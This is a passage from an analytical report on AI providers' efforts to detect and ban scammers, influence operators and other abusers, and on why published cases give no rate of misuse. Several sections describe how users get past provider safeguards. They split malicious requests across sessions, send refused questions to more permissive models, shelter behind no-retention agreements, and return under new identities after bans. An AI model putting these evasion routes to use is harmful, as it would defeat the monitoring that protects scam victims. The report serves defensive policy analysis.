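In the two cases where the company names the source of the lead, the source was outside the company. Automated monitoring may have found most of the others, and companies have good reason not to tell scammers how it found them. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the classifiers work.

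### Requests that look harmless

Most of what scammers ask for is ordinary. Anthropic banned a fake recruiter who asked Claude to make clumsy English sound like a native speaker's, as many honest job seekers do. OpenAI says that a meaningful share of the abuse it finds falls into a "gray zone", where translating a text or building a website could be innocent or criminal. The content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested also had trouble distinguishing innocent friendly chats from criminal ones.

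A classifier that flagged such requests would mostly catch honest people. If one account in 10,000 belonged to a scammer, a classifier that caught 95% of scammers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest users would flag about 105 honest accounts for every scammer it caught. In OpenAI's *Scams in the Age of AI* (2025), the investigator Jack Stubbs says his team therefore looks at patterns of behaviour rather than single messages. An account that translates romantic messages to 40 different people and keeps a table of their savings is much easier to recognise as a scammer's than one that translates a single love letter.

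Users can also divide a suspicious job into pieces that look innocent. In a hacking case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but its safeguards were less reliable when the user split the work across several smaller sessions. Scammers have even less to hide, because a message that builds trust needn't mention a crime.

Reading an account's whole history helps only if the AI provider has kept it. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't retain their conversations. Anthropic found that a platform for biology researchers in countries where Claude isn't offered had used a service with such an agreement to hide what the researchers were asking. Business customers want these agreements to protect legitimate secrets, so abolishing them would harm many innocent customers.

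### Open-weight models

No provider monitors an open-weight model running on a user's own computer. If the user first designs a system with a hosted model and then runs it on a local one, a ban by the hosted model's provider may come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on a local model, so Anthropic's ban interrupted the design work without stopping the system.

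ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned of this only because the user came back to ChatGPT for help with the reports.

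In October 2026 OpenAI reported another operation that it knew about largely from internal paperwork. Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, apparently without telling its local employees whom they worked for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create the campaign's content. A provider would find even less evidence of a scam office that did its bookkeeping by hand and used an open-weight model for its chats.

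### Resellers and stolen access

Resellers put another business between the AI company and the people using its model, so dozens of unrelated users may look to the company like one customer sending a strange mixture of requests. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen of a reseller's customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning the account cuts off all of them, including any honest ones, but doesn't identify the scammer.

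Criminals also use other people's access to AI models. One group of hackers stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks. Security Affairs' *Google*, an article on Google's February 2026 findings, describes a black market in stolen keys. It also describes Xanthorox, a supposedly private AI for phishing and malware that actually ran on commercial and open-source tools. Its buyers could have been using a monitored model without knowing it.

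OpenAI seems to be making resale harder. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports that in early November OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. New rules due to take effect on 20 November required intermediaries to get approval. These measures should raise the price of each extra account, much as phone checks do on social platforms.

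The article also reported complaints about a wave of bans on 8 November. Many came from people with shared or resold accounts, but some users said they had only ever used ChatGPT for themselves. OpenAI hadn't commented, so the scale of the bans and the reason for them are uncertain. OpenAI had earlier banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account 11 days later.

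### Several models in one operation

The dating-app studio used one company's model for conversation, another's for suggested replies and a third's for pictures. Anthropic could see what the AI personas wrote but wouldn't normally have seen the replies suggested to the gig workers. The picture model's provider might have seen only someone editing portraits. None of these companies could have understood the whole business from its own records unless the studio described it.

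If one provider refuses a request, an operator who uses several can also send it to another. When Claude wouldn't answer a question, the platform for biology researchers sent it to more permissive models. A scammer could do the same with a request for a forged document and keep using Claude or ChatGPT for translation.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) reports that when OpenAI banned accounts for such a scam in early 2025, Meta had recently found related activity that seemed to come from a new scam compound in Cambodia. Sharing between companies doesn't cover scammers' use of open-weight models or of providers that don't want to cooperate.

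### Operators who return

People whose accounts are banned can often open new ones. OpenAI believes the operators of "High Five" tried several times to come back. The biology platform regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban, and within weeks its developers were using subscriptions under new identities.

Large operations may keep spare accounts ready. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Most scam offices lack Alibaba's resources, but they can rent accounts from the same kinds of proxy service.

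Some operators move to a competitor after being banned. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, apparently the one with more than 100 political accounts, and OpenAI linked it to an actor it had banned the year before. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. It might have lost track of an operator who moved to a company that published nothing.

Bans still slow scammers down and can lead victims to ask awkward questions. After WhatsApp closed the fake investment groups, the scammers began writing messages that blamed a competitor for falsely reporting them. Victims who already trusted the "expert" may well have believed this, so a platform that closes a group could also tell its members why.

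### Why the cases don't give a rate of misuse

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and publicly reported more than 40 networks, including hackers and propagandists as well as scammers. A network can be anything from a few accounts to a large office, so the count doesn't measure how many people were involved.

The number of networks that escaped detection is unknown. The published cases would look the same whether the forty networks caught were 80% of 50 or 4% of 1,000. As with X's totals of removed bots, an increase in the number caught could reflect more misuse or better detection. Companies are also hard to compare because they have different numbers of users and choose different cases to publish.

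The published cases also aren't meant to be representative. Anthropic says its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse". A scammer who used Claude to correct the spelling in three emails would probably not appear. The companies also benefit from publishing successful investigations, and they can't report on networks they missed.

To estimate the rate of scam use, a company would have to take a random sample of accounts, have people review them, and publish the results with the likely error. Anthropic did something slightly similar for another purpose when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But a random sample would require staff to read the private conversations of many people who weren't suspected of anything,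 and reviewers would still mistake some scammers for translators.

### Whether people use ChatGPT more to spot scams

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. A typical user pastes in a suspicious text message and asks whether it is genuine. Stubbs says that for every scam operation his team disrupted over several months in 2025, the team also found people using ChatGPT to check that same scam.

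The ratio's meaning depends on what OpenAI counted. Stubbs first describes it as up to three scam-checking interactions for each interaction with a scammer, then as three people protecting themselves for each attempt by a scammer. These are different measures, because one scammer might ask for hundreds of translations a day while a worried person might ask only one question.

OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from September 2025, reports about 15 million scam-checking messages a month. If the ratio of scam-checking to scamming also counts messages, scammers were sending ChatGPT at least 5 million a month. The personas on the dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about 5 million a month. If OpenAI had overlooked one operation of that size, the true ratio would have been about 1.5 instead of 3. The comparison is rough because the dating apps used another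 company's model seven months later, and OpenAI may have excluded automated API traffic from the ratio.

People who ask "is this a scam?" state their purpose, so they are also much easier to count than scammers, who may ask only for a translation. OpenAI can count only the scammers it recognises. If it recognised fewer than a third of their messages, scammers used ChatGPT more than people checking for scams did.

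Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more losses than it causes, because a scammer can send one AI-written message to thousands of people and one good answer can protect somebody's life savings. Many checks may come from people who were already suspicious and wouldn't have paid. OpenAI found that ChatGPT correctly identified every operation at least some of the time, but that doesn't show how often it was wrong. The models that Lu and Butler tested made many mistakes on scammers' opening messages.

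The 15 million messages suggest that many people find the service useful, but older people, who stand to lose the most, may be benefiting less. OpenAI cites a survey of 1,034 American adults in which 36% had used AI to help spot a scam. Only 16% of older people had done so, and they were more worried about falling for one.
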